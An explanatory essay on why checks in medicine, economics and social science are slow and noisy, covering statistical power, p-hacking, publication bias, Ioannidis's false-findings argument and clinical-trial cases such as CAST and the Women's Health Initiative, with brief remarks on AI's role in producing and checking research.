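# Slow and noisy feedback in medicine, economics and social science, and what AI-generated research does to it

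## Fields where checks exist but are slow and noisy

Observation can show that a claim in medicine, economics or the social sciences is wrong, as when a drug fails to prevent strokes or a tax cut fails to raise investment. But this evidence takes longer to arrive than in mathematics or software engineering, and it is often unclear. Years can pass between a claim and the first evidence that could show it to be wrong, a gap called feedback delay. Results also contain noise, or variation that does not come from the effect under study, so a single test can mislead. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code, can now draft research papers and run statistical analyses. They reduce the work needed to produce claims in these fields and to carry out some of the checks.

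### Between machine-checked proof and questions of value

Some claims take seconds to check. A mathematician who writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, can have software confirm every step. A programmer can run new code against unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians and programmers already check AI-written proofs and code this way. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a machine-checked proof establishes the statement the mathematician typed, which may differ from the one they had in mind.

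Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that AI training works best on tasks that are easy to check. For these tasks, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the quality of the answer, and answers are easy to rank. His counterexample is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

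Some questions cannot be settled by any experiment. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1966; first published in 1953) opens with the economist John Neville Keynes's distinction between knowledge of what is and criteria for what ought to be. Whether extra tutoring raises children's maths scores is a question about what is, but whether a school should pay for tutoring or for music lessons is partly about what ought to be, because two people who agreed on every effect of both could still choose differently.

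Most of medicine, economics and social science falls between these ends. The tutoring question has an answer, and researchers know how to look for it, but they cannot find it by running a computer program.

### Four properties of a check

How useful a check is depends on four properties. Delay is the time until the result comes in. Resource use is the money, labour and participants the check requires. Noise is how far a single result can be from the truth by chance. Room for dispute is how much competent people can disagree about whether a given result counts against the claim.

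| Check | Delay | Cost | Noise | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Time to recruit patients, plus the time the outcome takes to appear | High: staff must enrol, treat and follow every patient | Falls as more patients take part | Moderate: do the trial's patients and outcomes match those that matter in practice? |
| Replication (the same claim, new data) | Short for an online survey, long for a field study | Varies just as widely | Falls with sample size, as in a trial | Considerable: is it the same claim, and what counts as success? |
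| Policy outcome | Often years, on the policy's own timetable | Measurement may be cheap, but nobody can rerun the policy at will | High: few places or periods to compare, and much else changes meanwhile | Large: nobody observes what would have happened without the policy |

There are some figures on the time and labour that replication takes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to test published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that took part, says the programme began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026. Its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) puts the number of researchers involved at 865. These totals cover hundreds of checks of several kinds, and a single replication can be far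 quicker.

SCORE also shows that whether a paper counts as replicated can depend on the measure of success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 published measures to their replications, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some of that spread arises because not every measure could be applied to every paper, though most measures covered most of the sample. Researchers have not agreed on which measure is best.

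Disagreements about policy can go on indefinitely. Economists rarely get a decisive experiment, and Friedman thought this "renders the weeding-out of unsuccessful hypotheses slow and difficult" (quoted in *Milton Friedman On Economic Methodology*, socialscience.international). He added that failed hypotheses keep coming back.

### Effect size, p-value and power

In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly split 800 pupils into two groups of 400, give one group a year of extra maths tutoring, and test everyone at the end. The tutored pupils score 3 points higher on average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual pupils' scores spread around the average, is 15 points.

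The effect size is how large the difference is, which here is 3 points. Dividing that by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect size of 0.2. Standardised effect sizes, of which Cohen's d is the most common, let researchers compare studies that used different tests. An effect of 0.2 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a tutored pupil picked at random would outscore an untutored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if tutoring had no effect.

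Researchers use the p-value to judge whether a gap of 3 points could be due to chance. The American Statistical Association defines it informally, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model assumes that tutoring does nothing, and the p-value is about 0.005. This means that if tutoring were useless, roughly one study in 200 of this design would still show a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

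The calculation behind the 0.005 assumes that tutoring is useless, so it is a mistake to read the number as the probability that tutoring is useless. That probability also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this kind of mistake in every group, including statisticians and methods teachers.

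A p-value also doesn't measure how big an effect is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe two trials that observe exactly the same difference between treatments. One has a p-value of 0.13 and the other 0.003, purely because the second trial is twice as precise. A reader who looked only at significance would think that the trials conflicted. The paper also stresses that the calculation assumes nobody chose the analysis because of the p-value it gave, which people tend to forget. If somebody did, a small p-value may reflect only that choice.

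Researchers calculate statistical power when planning a study. It is the probability that the study will detect an effect of a given size (normally, that the result will reach significance) if the effect is real. With 400 pupils in each group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, power is about 80%. With 100 in each group it drops to about 29%, so about seven in ten such studies would miss a real benefit.

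### Reproduction, robustness check and replication

A second team that doubts the tutoring result can check it in three different ways, whose names researchers have long used interchangeably. The definitions here follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025).

A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the same data. The team obtains the file of test scores, reruns the calculation and checks whether it again gives 3 points and 0.005. This would catch a mistyped figure or a results table that does not match the analysis. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* calls this a baseline quality check, in which success confirms accurate reporting but failure may mean only that the original authors documented their steps badly or that the software has since changed.

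A robustness check analyses the same data in other reasonable ways. If a tutoring study left out pupils who moved away in the spring, for example, a check might include them, adjust for last year's scores, or compare pass rates instead of average scores. If the benefit of tutoring appears only when those pupils are left out, the claim depends on a decision that most readers never saw. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, trace differences between analyses to vague research questions, alternative definitions of a concept, data preparation, the choice of statistical model and plain errors. They and their colleagues gave each of 100 published claims to at least five analysts, and about a quarter of the reanalyses did not support the original conclusion.

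A replication tests the claim on data that the original study did not use. The second team could recruit 800 pupils elsewhere, or find existing school records that cover a similar programme. No replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today would have to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. For tutoring, the equivalent question might be whether online sessions count. When the new result disagrees with the old one, defenders of the original can reasonably point to such differences, and a single failure may also be due to chance.

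A claim can pass one check and fail another, or pass all of them and still mislead. If the tutors had drilled pupils on the exact kinds of question in the test, the numbers would reproduce, the gap would survive other analyses, and it would appear again in new schools that used the same tutors' manual and test, but the pupils might be no better at mathematics. Tyner and colleagues note more generally that an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure or another design flaw.

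### What noise costs

Small samples are noisy. In simulations that the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* presents, group averages jump about from one small sample to the next and settle down only at around 80 people per group. The remedy is more people, and there is a standard rule for how many. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, proposed it as a formula that drug-company statisticians could carry in their heads. For a comparison of two groups with a two-sided significance threshold of 5% and power of 80%:

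people per group ≈ 16 / (standardised effect size)²

Lehr's 16 is 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, rounded up. To reach significance, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Chance pushes the observed difference up or down, so for four studies in five to reach significance, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 from zero. The 2.8 is squared because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, and the result is doubled because both groups contribute error.

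An effect of 0.5 therefore needs about 64 people per group, one of 0.2 needs 400, and one of 0.1 needs 1,600. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Under the stricter standard of a 1% threshold and 95% power, the 16 in Lehr's formula becomes 36, and the tutoring study would need 900 pupils per group.

Effects small enough to need large samples are common. In the replications by Tyner and colleagues, the median correlation, another measure of effect size, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats. *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes*, from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, gives the total sample needed as 8 divided by the square of the correlation, which is 128 people for 0.25 and 800 for 0.10. A team that relied on the larger correlation and recruited 128 people would have about a one in five chance of detecting the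 smaller effect.

Two sound studies of a real effect can appear to contradict each other even when each has 80% power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that both will reach significance 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In 32% of cases only one will, and the pair will look like a finding and its refutation.

Sometimes there are no more participants to recruit. If 25 American states adopt a policy and 25 do not, applying the rule in reverse shows that a plain comparison would reliably detect only differences of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and few policies have effects that large. Economists have better designs than a plain comparison, but they are still limited to 50 states.

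### Why delay is a separate problem

More money and volunteers reduce noise much more than they reduce delay. To test whether a cancer treatment raises the share of patients alive after five years, a trial must follow the last patient to join for five years, whether it has 500 patients or 50,000. The larger trial gives a more precise answer on the same date. It will also record more deaths early on, so it may support a firm conclusion about survival at one year, but a treatment that helps in the first year may no longer help by the fifth.

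Delays add up when the design of each study depends on the previous result. Three five-year trials run in sequence take at least fifteen years, even if the laboratory can test a hundred compounds at once. Meanwhile, doctors prescribe, governments legislate and other researchers build on the claim as it stands. Tyner and colleagues tested claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, so the claims had been in circulation for roughly eight to seventeen years when the replications came out in April 2026.

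Full assessments take so much time and effort that the SCORE programme set out to build algorithms that quickly score the credibility of claims and point researchers to the ones that need a closer look, according to *Systematizing confidence in open research and evidence (SCORE)* (2026). Cunningham expects language models to do a related kind of checking, with documents carrying a list of the properties that several models have verified. Reproductions and robustness checks are natural candidates for automation, since they need only the data, a computer and skilled labour. A replication of the tutoring study, however, still needs several hundred new pupils and a school year. AI reduces the work needed to make a claim and to test it in some ways, but not necessarily at the same rate.

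## How false findings get published

An honest, competent study can still report an effect that does not exist. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of a useless treatment will reach significance by chance. The share of published findings that are false can be much higher than one in twenty, because it also depends on how many of the tested ideas were true and which results get published.

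### Positive predictive value

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis set out the arithmetic in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He wanted to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of statistically significant findings that are true. It depends on R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests; on power, written 1 − β, where β is the chance of missing a real effect; and on the significance threshold α, normally 0.05:

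PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R is 100/900, or 1/9. With power of 0.8, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. They also get false positives for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45. So 80 of the 125 significant findings are true, a PPV of 64%. Lower power makes a significant finding less likely to be true. With power of 0.2, they detect only 20 real effects but still get 45 false positives, and the PPV falls to 31%.

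Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, calculates the odds that a statistically significant finding is true by multiplying the odds before the study by power divided by α. With α at 0.05 and power at 0.8, the multiplier is 16, so odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9. At a power of 0.2, the multiplier is only 4.

Ioannidis then added bias (u), the share of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive because of how they designed, analysed or presented the study. If u is 20% and power is 0.8, researchers report 4 of the 20 missed real effects as positive, which raises the number of true positives to 84. They also report 171 of the 855 correct negatives as positive, which raises the number of false positives to 216. Only 28% of the positive findings are then true, even though every study had good power.

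His estimates for different kinds of research, which include assumed amounts of bias, vary widely. He put the PPV at about 85% for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, and at about 20% for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology where one hypothesis in eleven is true. The lowest values come from searches through very many candidates. In his example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia when about ten links are real. With 60% power, they would find about six real links and roughly 5,000 false ones.

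### Publication bias, p-hacking and forking paths

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up, and journals to publish, positive results more often than negative ones. In the example with power of 0.8 and no other bias, 875 of the 1,000 tests come out negative. If those results go unpublished, readers see the 125 positive findings and can't tell how many other ideas were tested and failed.

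Much of this filtering happens before a journal sees anything. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that followed 221 proposals for survey experiments. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed applied microeconomists anonymously, and roughly 30% said that in the past five years they had abandoned a study or held back a paper after a null result.

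P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the wanted result, without disclosing the others. With five independent tests of a useless treatment, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 23%, and with twenty it is 64%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the risk rises more slowly. In the same survey, about half of the economists said they had at least once reported only some of their outcomes or analyses. About a quarter had picked control variables after looking at the results, and 18% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing what difference it made. Some of those choices may have had good reasons. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code over many steps, can try more analyses than a person has time for.

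An analyst can also run a single test, in good faith, and still have too high a chance of a false positive. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. If the tutoring in the earlier example is useless, the analyst might still notice a wider gap between tutored and untutored girls than between tutored and untutored boys. She might then test only the girls, because they attended more sessions. If the gap had been wider among boys, she would have found an equally sensible reason to test only them. Her chance of a false positive is nearly 10%, the same as if she had run both tests. The p-value she reports is correct only if she would have tested the girls whatever the data looked like.

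It can be hard to tell whether researchers chose an analysis for good reasons or because it gave a significant result. A 2019 paper found that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days, by about one percentage point for every 10°F. When a critic corrected errors in the paper, including temperatures averaged by Greenwich time instead of local time, and added many more years of data, the link disappeared. The original authors acknowledged errors but replied that the link returned once they left out applicants from China, a quarter of their sample. They argued that most of these applicants relied on a special law that left judges little discretion. David Roodman, who vets research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejected that reason because judges differed widely in how they treated Chinese applicants. One granted asylum to fewer than 5% of them, another to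 more than 90%, and the rest were spread evenly in between. *Who cares when a research claim is found to be in error?* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes Roodman's conclusion that the most likely explanation is p-hacking or some other filtering in which researchers, "consciously or not", drift toward significant results.

### Why significant results exaggerate

Selection also distorts the size of real effects. If the tutoring study had a true benefit of 3 points and 100 pupils in each group, the observed gap would have to be at least 4.2 points to reach significance. Every significant study of this size would therefore overstate the benefit, and a study that measured it correctly, at 3 points, would count as a null result. The table assumes a true benefit of 3 points throughout and uses the bell-curve approximation.

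| Pupils per group | Power | Smallest gain that reaches significance | Average gain among studies that find a significant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 80% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 29% | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 20 | about 10% | 9.3 points | 11.5 points |

With 20 pupils per group, a study with a statistically significant result would report, on average, almost four times the true benefit of tutoring. About one in twenty significant results would wrongly suggest that tutoring lowers scores.

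Brodeur and colleagues cite a comparison that fits this pattern. In randomised trials of "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice or message is presented, the average effect was 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 points in larger trials by "nudge units", teams set up to run such trials. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the interventions may also have differed.

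### Power and bunching in economics

Nobody can calculate a study's power from its result alone, because power depends on the true effect. *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2017) instead estimated power using 159 meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same question and together contained 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies. It used pooled estimates from each area as stand-ins for the true effect, and counted a result as adequately powered if its standard error was no larger than that effect divided by 2.8, the number behind Lehr's rule. In half of the areas, nearly 90% of results were underpowered. Median power was 18% or less.

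The 2016 working-paper version adds that at least a fifth of the areas had no adequately powered estimate, yet on average 44% of the estimates in those areas were statistically significant. The researchers also compared the average reported effect in each area with the average from adequately powered estimates alone. Where this comparison was possible, the reported average was at least twice as large in about half of the areas and at least four times as large in a third.

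These figures depend on using pooled averages as stand-ins for the true effects. Selective reporting inflates those averages, so true power would be even lower. But a single average is a poor guide where the real effect differs between countries or periods, and a study of a place with a large effect would have more power than this method estimates. Power appears similarly low in other fields. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues examined 16,649 tests in political science and found median power of about 10%. In medicine, a survey cited in the working paper found that the median power to detect a 30% reduction in risk was 13%.

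Signs of selection also appear in p-values. Without selection, the number of results should change smoothly across the significance threshold. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.25 and 0.10 and too many just under 0.05. They estimated that the surplus made up 10–20% of the tests that narrowly reached significance, and concluded that researchers had chosen specifications that produced significant results.

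Gorajek and Malin (2021), in *Comment on "Star Wars"*, checked some questionable assumptions in the 2016 paper's method and supported its conclusions. Roodman later found a gap in the paper's reasoning, which he and the original authors corrected in *Corrigendum to "Star Wars"* (2026). Journals' preference for significant results can produce this pattern by itself, which the 2016 paper had said was impossible. If journals print every significant result and a tenth of the rest, for example, results pile up at the threshold without any p-hacking. Roodman and his coauthors think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

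Unpublished manuscripts help separate what authors do from what journals do. For the 2023 study, Brodeur and his co-authors gathered more than 20,000 test statistics from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* between 2013 and 2018. The bunching was already present in the initial submissions, although some of these papers had probably been through review at other journals. Editors were more likely to reject the papers with the most bunching, reviewers favoured significant results, and peer review had little effect overall. De Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, largely confirmed the findings, although some tests for bunching were sensitive to modelling choices.

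### How rewards for output favour weak methods

Psychologists have known about low statistical power since at least 1962, when the statistician Jacob Cohen drew attention to it. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) gathered 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations was 0.24, and it had not risen in five decades. They suggest that weak methods spread when careers depend on publication counts, even if every scientist is honest, and they built a simulation to test whether this could happen.

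The simulation has 100 laboratories. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and each laboratory starts with power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, so 64% of positive findings are true, as in the example above. Laboratories differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. With W for power and e for effort, the false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

This gives 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at the minimum effort of 1. Less effort also means faster work. Journals in the simulation publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with a high publication score founds a new one that copies its methods with small random changes.

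The formulas imply a strong incentive to cut effort. A laboratory at minimum effort starts 1.6 times as many projects as a careful one and gets a positive result from 68% of them, compared with 12.5%. It therefore publishes almost nine times as many new findings, but 88% of them are false. In the simulations, effort collapsed and false discoveries rose, although no laboratory cheated or planned the change.

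Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories replicate one another's work under generous terms. Every replication was publishable, at half the value of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell, though more slowly, because some careless laboratories escaped checking and had the highest scores.

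The simulation's result depends heavily on the rule that negative results earn nothing. If they earned as much as positive ones, a careless laboratory would earn 1.6 times as much as a careful one, and only because it works faster. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, and the lack of change in statistical power over time is consistent with it, but power may also have stayed low because small studies are cheaper and easier to run.

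### Is most published research false?

Ioannidis wrote that his title's claim could be proven. His critics replied that the proof rests on numbers nobody has measured. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that we cannot know the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. The PPV depends heavily on this probability. With power of 0.8 and 20% bias, the PPV is 28% if a tenth of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, but 78% if half are.

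Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the argument partly circular. In Ioannidis's calculations, the only kinds of study that reach a PPV of 50% are the ones he gave at least a 50% chance of being right at the outset. They blamed this on his treating all significant results alike, whether p was 0.05 or 0.001, and on his bias term, which limits what any study can show. With R at 1/9 and u at 20%, the PPV would be only 36% even if studies never missed a real effect and never produced a false positive by chance.

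Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his formulas work with any significance threshold, and that the PPV is probably below half for most research outside large randomised trials even without bias. He considered the ceiling a useful feature of the model, and it does describe a real danger, since a larger sample cannot fix a faulty measurement. But he assumed that bias turns the same share of negative results into positive ones however strict the threshold, and it is much harder to p-hack a result to 0.001 than to 0.05. Goodman and Greenland are right that this is not a proof, because the formula shows what follows from given values of the prior odds (R) and bias (u) but does not establish those values.

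They also disputed his claim that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams chase the same question. They pointed out that more studies produce more false positives but don't raise the proportion of positive results that are false. Both sides have a point, because they count different things. If ten teams each test all 1,000 hypotheses with power of 0.8 and no bias, 64% of their significant results are still true. But at least one team will report a positive result for about 361 of the 900 false hypotheses. Someone who hears only that a team has found an effect will therefore be misled far more than 36% of the time.

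The model also treats each hypothesis as either true or false, which leaves out errors in the size and direction of an effect. Few effects in social science are exactly zero. The biostatistician Jeffrey Leek responded to this point in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper* (2013), arguing that if no null hypothesis is ever true, all published research is true by Ioannidis's standard. That follows from the definition, but a study with 20 pupils per group that reports a gain of 11.5 points when the true gain is 3 also counts as a true positive, and it would badly mislead a school that relied on it.

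In *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, Jager and Leek (2014) tried to estimate the share of false findings from data instead of assumptions. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals. Significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect, and lie closer to zero when there is one. From the mixture, they estimated that 14% of the significant results were false. P-hacking undermines this method because the smallest of twenty chance p-values also tends to lie near zero and can pass for a real effect.

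Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) answered several of the criticisms in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*. They used only clinical trials, took one p-value from each abstract, and estimated the largest share of false positives consistent with the data, which was 13% (95% interval 8% to 21%). They also found clear evidence that publication bias inflates reported effects.

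These estimates are much closer to Ioannidis's figures than the titles suggest. He had put the PPV of a good randomised trial at 85%, meaning that 15% of positive findings would be false. Clinical trials in leading journals are among the most reliable research, so a low rate of false findings there is weak evidence of a low rate in exploratory epidemiology or economics. Askarov and co-authors judge that a significant result in a leading economics journal is about as likely to be a false positive as not, and that experimental evidence is notably better, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024).

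Replication raises the PPV whatever R is, provided the two studies do not share a bias. If researchers repeat all 1,000 tests with power of 0.8 and count only hypotheses that reach significance twice, 64 true and about two false ones remain, which gives a PPV of 97%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this case in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, citing a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 links studied at least three times, six replicated consistently.

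## Clinical trials as medicine's check

Randomised controlled trials have safeguards against most of the ways false findings get published. In these trials, investigators randomly assign patients to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo (a dummy pill). The safeguards are slow and expensive, and some fail.

### The stages of a trial

Suppose investigators want to know whether a new drug saves lives after a heart attack. They first write a protocol specifying the patients, the dose, the comparison and a single primary outcome, here death within two years. They also work out how many patients they need. If 10% of patients would die without the drug and 8% with it, the standardised effect is only 0.07, and Lehr's rule gives about 3,300 patients per group.

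Before the first patient joins, researchers register the trial by posting its design in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Outsiders can later use the entry to spot whether results were never published or the primary outcome was changed. Filling in the entry is quick, but ethical approval and contracts with hospitals can take months.

Recruitment can take years. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme on the health of older women, enrolled participants between 1993 and 1998. AI tools that search medical records for eligible patients may shorten recruitment. Investigators who accept a broad range of patients guard against a result that holds only for unusually healthy ones.

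A computer can randomly assign a trial's patients to groups in seconds. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance. Investigators hide the next assignment from the recruiting doctor, who might otherwise steer sicker patients towards the drug. Where they can, they also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment, because expectations affect how people report and judge symptoms.

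Follow-up continues until two years after the last patient joins. Investigators try to trace everyone, because the groups stop being comparable if the frailest patients drop out of one of them. An independent board reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial early if the drug is clearly helping or harming patients.

The investigators then follow an analysis plan they wrote in advance, which limits p-hacking. They count each patient in that patient's randomly assigned group, even if the patient stopped taking the pills. Publication adds more delay. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, list figures Ioannidis collected for AIDS trials run between 1986 and 1996. The median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. Researchers typically took another 1.4 years to submit a paper, and journals took 0.8 years to publish it.

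Finally, a guideline committee weighs the trial against others on the same question, which protects patients from treatment based on one fluke result. In one British study that Morris and colleagues list, the median gap between research and the guideline that used it was 8 years, and the longest was 49.

### Cost, duration and the 17-year figure

Companies test most drugs in three phases before applying for approval, ending with a large phase 3 trial. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that phase 3 lasts 38 months on average, and 58 months for cancer drugs. The average phase 3 trial enrols 630 patients and costs about $33.5 million, or $53,180 per patient. A trial of that size would be too small to test the heart drug in the example, because with 315 patients per group it could reliably detect a fall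 in deaths from 10% only if the rate fell to about 4% or lower.

Their figures for the intervals between stages add up to almost ten years from the start of laboratory and animal work to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 8.5% of drugs that enter this process are approved.

*Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* cites other estimates of the median cost of a phase 3 trial, ranging from $19 million to $200 million. Publicly funded trials can be much cheaper. *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies* puts federal spending on American cancer trials at $7.5 million per completed phase 3 trial.

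There is only weak evidence that research takes 17 years on average to reach medical practice, though researchers and policymakers often repeat the figure. Three studies arrived at 17 years, but Morris and colleagues found that each measured a different part of the process. One of them added up averages from separate studies of different stages. One of those stages took anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and using that full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Of the 23 papers that Morris and colleagues reviewed, only one followed research through to its use in practice.

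The average also hides big differences between treatments. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Doctors gave another heart drug, lidocaine, as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Lidocaine is an example of feedback delay, which is different from the slow spread of good ideas that the 17-year figure describes.

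### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors reasoned that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The FDA had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for patients with dangerous or troublesome rhythm disorders. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes heavy marketing that played down the risk that the drugs would cause new rhythm problems. According to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989.

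The US government's heart institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987 to test the reasoning. Every patient first tried the drugs openly, and only the 1,727 (75%) whose extra beats the drugs suppressed were randomised. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the response doctors were looking for.

The monitoring board reviewed the results in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs within days. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), causing about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, looked safer and stayed in the trial. Investigators later stopped testing it too, after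 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

Doctors could not have discovered this through ordinary practice. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months without the drugs and about four with them. Heart patients die often enough that four deaths would seem like bad luck, and the drug would appear to be working on each patient's heart recording.

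Doctors still disagree about which patients the CAST result applies to. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, argues that guidelines wrongly applied the result to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom CAST did not study. It also points out that few CAST patients had received the procedures now routinely used to reopen blocked arteries.

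### Why surrogate endpoints are quick and unreliable

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that investigators use in place of the outcome that matters, such as extra heartbeats in place of death. It speeds up a trial because it changes within days or weeks and because every patient provides a measurement, whereas most of the information in a survival trial comes from the patients who die. If the heart drug in the example also lowered blood pressure by 5 points, and patients' readings had a standard deviation of 15, a trial of blood pressure would need 144 patients per group instead of 3,300.

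A surrogate measurement can predict death without causing it. Frequent extra heartbeats may be a sign of damaged heart muscle, so removing them may leave the damage in place. A drug can also improve the surrogate and do harm by another route, as happened in CAST. To trust a surrogate, researchers need several trials in which treatments that improved it also improved the real outcome. These are the long trials that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Even then, a new type of drug may have a side effect that did not appear in any of them.

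A small British trial of another rhythm drug, lorcainide, could have served as a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how investigators gave the drug to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Six weeks later, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against rhythm disturbances and said they had not designed the trial to study survival.

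Regulators still rely on surrogates, especially for cancer. *Cost per Event Averted in Cancer Trials in the Adjuvant Setting* examined drugs that patients take after their main treatment to stop a cancer returning. For every such drug it approved between January 2018 and March 2022, the FDA based its decision on how long patients went without a relapse or similar event, rather than on how long they lived. Relapse matters to patients in its own right, so it is a better surrogate than extra heartbeats, but a drug can delay relapse without lengthening life.

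Approvals also rest on less replication than they used to. According to *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, the share backed by at least two pivotal trials (the main trials in an application) fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. The share that relied only on surrogates did not change significantly.

### Hormone therapy and the dispute over age

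In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with the hormone progestin. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that they took it to treat menopausal symptoms and because they believed it would prevent heart disease and dementia. That belief came largely from observational studies, which compared women who chose hormones with women who did not.

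The Women's Health Initiative randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a pill combining estrogen and progestin or to a placebo. It planned to follow them for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, because the harms outweighed the benefits. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that, per 10,000 women per year, those on hormones had 7 more heart disease events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The added risk to each woman was small, but millions of women were taking the pills.

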